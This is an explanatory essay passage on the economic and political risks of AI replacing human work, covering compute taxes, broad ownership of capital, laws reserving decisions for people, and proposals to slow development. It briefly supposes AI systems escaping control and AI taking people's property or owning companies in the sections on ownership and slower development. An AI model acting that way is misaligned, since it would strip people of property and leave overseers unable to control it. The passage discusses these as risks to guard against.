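Redistribution also makes people depend on the government, whereas a government funded by workers' taxes depends on them to keep working. If the government paid every resident $2,500 a month out of AI profits, it could threaten to stop paying people who protest. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that redistribution moves the burden from the economy to the state, at a time when the state has less need of its citizens.

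### Taxes on compute

Kulveit and colleagues list several ways of limiting AI's influence, and expect most to be stopgaps. One is a progressive tax on income from AI, which would pay for transfers and subsidise human work. A tax on compute would have a similar aim and might be easier to collect, because data centres are large and hard to hide.

The effect of a compute tax on wages depends on the supply of compute. If firms can buy as much compute as they like at $3 a unit, a tax of $2 a unit raises the cap on the accountant's hourly wage from $6 to $10. If the supply is fixed, buyers still pay $3 a unit and the owners of the compute pay the tax out of their profits. Her wage does not rise, but the government could send her money from the tax.

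The main weakness of a compute tax is that compute, unlike an oil field, can move. A company can build its next data centre in another country and sell its services over the internet. The tax would also fall as heavily on a search for new medicines as on software that replaces clerks, unless officials could tell the two apart.

In late 2026, the American tax system still favoured machines over workers. A 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of new servers in the year they buy them, while employers pay payroll tax on every worker's wages. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies brought in 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

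### Broad ownership of capital

If everyone owned part of the machines, everyone would have an income when the machines did the work. Norway's oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion in April 2025, or over $300,000 per person. The government's guideline is to spend about 3% of the fund a year, which comes to roughly $9,000 per person. That would usefully supplement a wage but not replace one in a country as expensive as Norway.

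OpenAI's early investors could once receive at most 100 times what they put in, and any profit beyond that was to go to the non-profit that controlled the company. Alexander thought this was about as responsible as an AI company could be, because it would have left most of the gains from superintelligence to the public. OpenAI removed the cap when it reorganised in October 2025, and the non-profit received about 26% of the shares instead.

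People can also lose what they own. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold theirs cheaply, and a few buyers ended up with most of the valuable companies. A fund that nobody can sell avoids this, but its managers hold the power that goes with the shares. If AI systems could take what people owned, shares would be no safer than any other property.

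Public schemes were still small in late 2026. An American law passed in 2025 offers $1,000, invested in the stock market, to each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 5% a year, that would grow to about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday.

### Decisions that only people may take

Laws can also bar AI systems from owning property or reserve some decisions for people, such as sentencing a criminal, dismissing a worker or launching a weapon. One aim is to preserve the chance that someone will refuse, as a human judge could if an eviction required her signature. Such laws would also keep some people necessary, however capable machines became.

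Rules that keep people in charge can fail when people only sign off on decisions they haven't really made, like an employee who approves 2,000 job rejections in a morning. Such rules also cost money, and the more they cost, the harder companies will try to get around them. A country that kept people in charge of its factories or army might fall behind one that did not, so Kulveit and colleagues think the rules need international agreement to last.

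Progress has been patchy. The EU has postponed its human oversight requirements. In November 2024, the presidents of the United States and China agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but did not sign a treaty. That year, Utah passed a law that forbids its public bodies to treat AI as a legal person. This should make it harder for an AI to own a company there, but a single state can do little about an AI that owns a company elsewhere.

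### Slower development

Slower progress would give institutions time to change while governments still needed workers. Laine argues that people should secure protections while they have leverage, though he does not call for a pause. If building a public fund and reforming the tax system took ten years, people would be much safer if AI replaced them over twenty years than over five.

The strongest objection to an enforced pause comes from people who share the worry. Drago and Laine argue that anyone with the power to stop AI everywhere would also have the power to control it. The campaign group PauseAI proposes a global body that could decide when anyone may train a model with more than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a threshold that a model OpenAI released in 2019 already exceeds. PauseAI concedes that such a body could become a single point of failure. Drago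 and Laine compare this with the Soviet state, which was supposed to wither away and instead gave Stalin his power.

Drago and Laine want to change which kinds of AI people build. Governments would fund defences against engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and AI that escapes control, so that nobody had an excuse to restrict access to the technology. Companies would build tools that make workers more productive, and would spread them as widely as possible. The objection is that a firm will buy the tool that replaces a worker as soon as it is cheaper than the tool that helps her. Drago and Laine admit that fewer people would be able to compete with AI over time, but they hope that by then ownership and control of AI would be so widespread that people no longer needed to compete.

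In late 2026, a slowdown in AI development had public support but little legal force. No government had adopted the prohibition on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute's petition calls for. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions under AGI as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very bad consequences. That may help explain the lack of action, since governments find it hard to give up growth that voters would notice to guard against something that probably won't happen.
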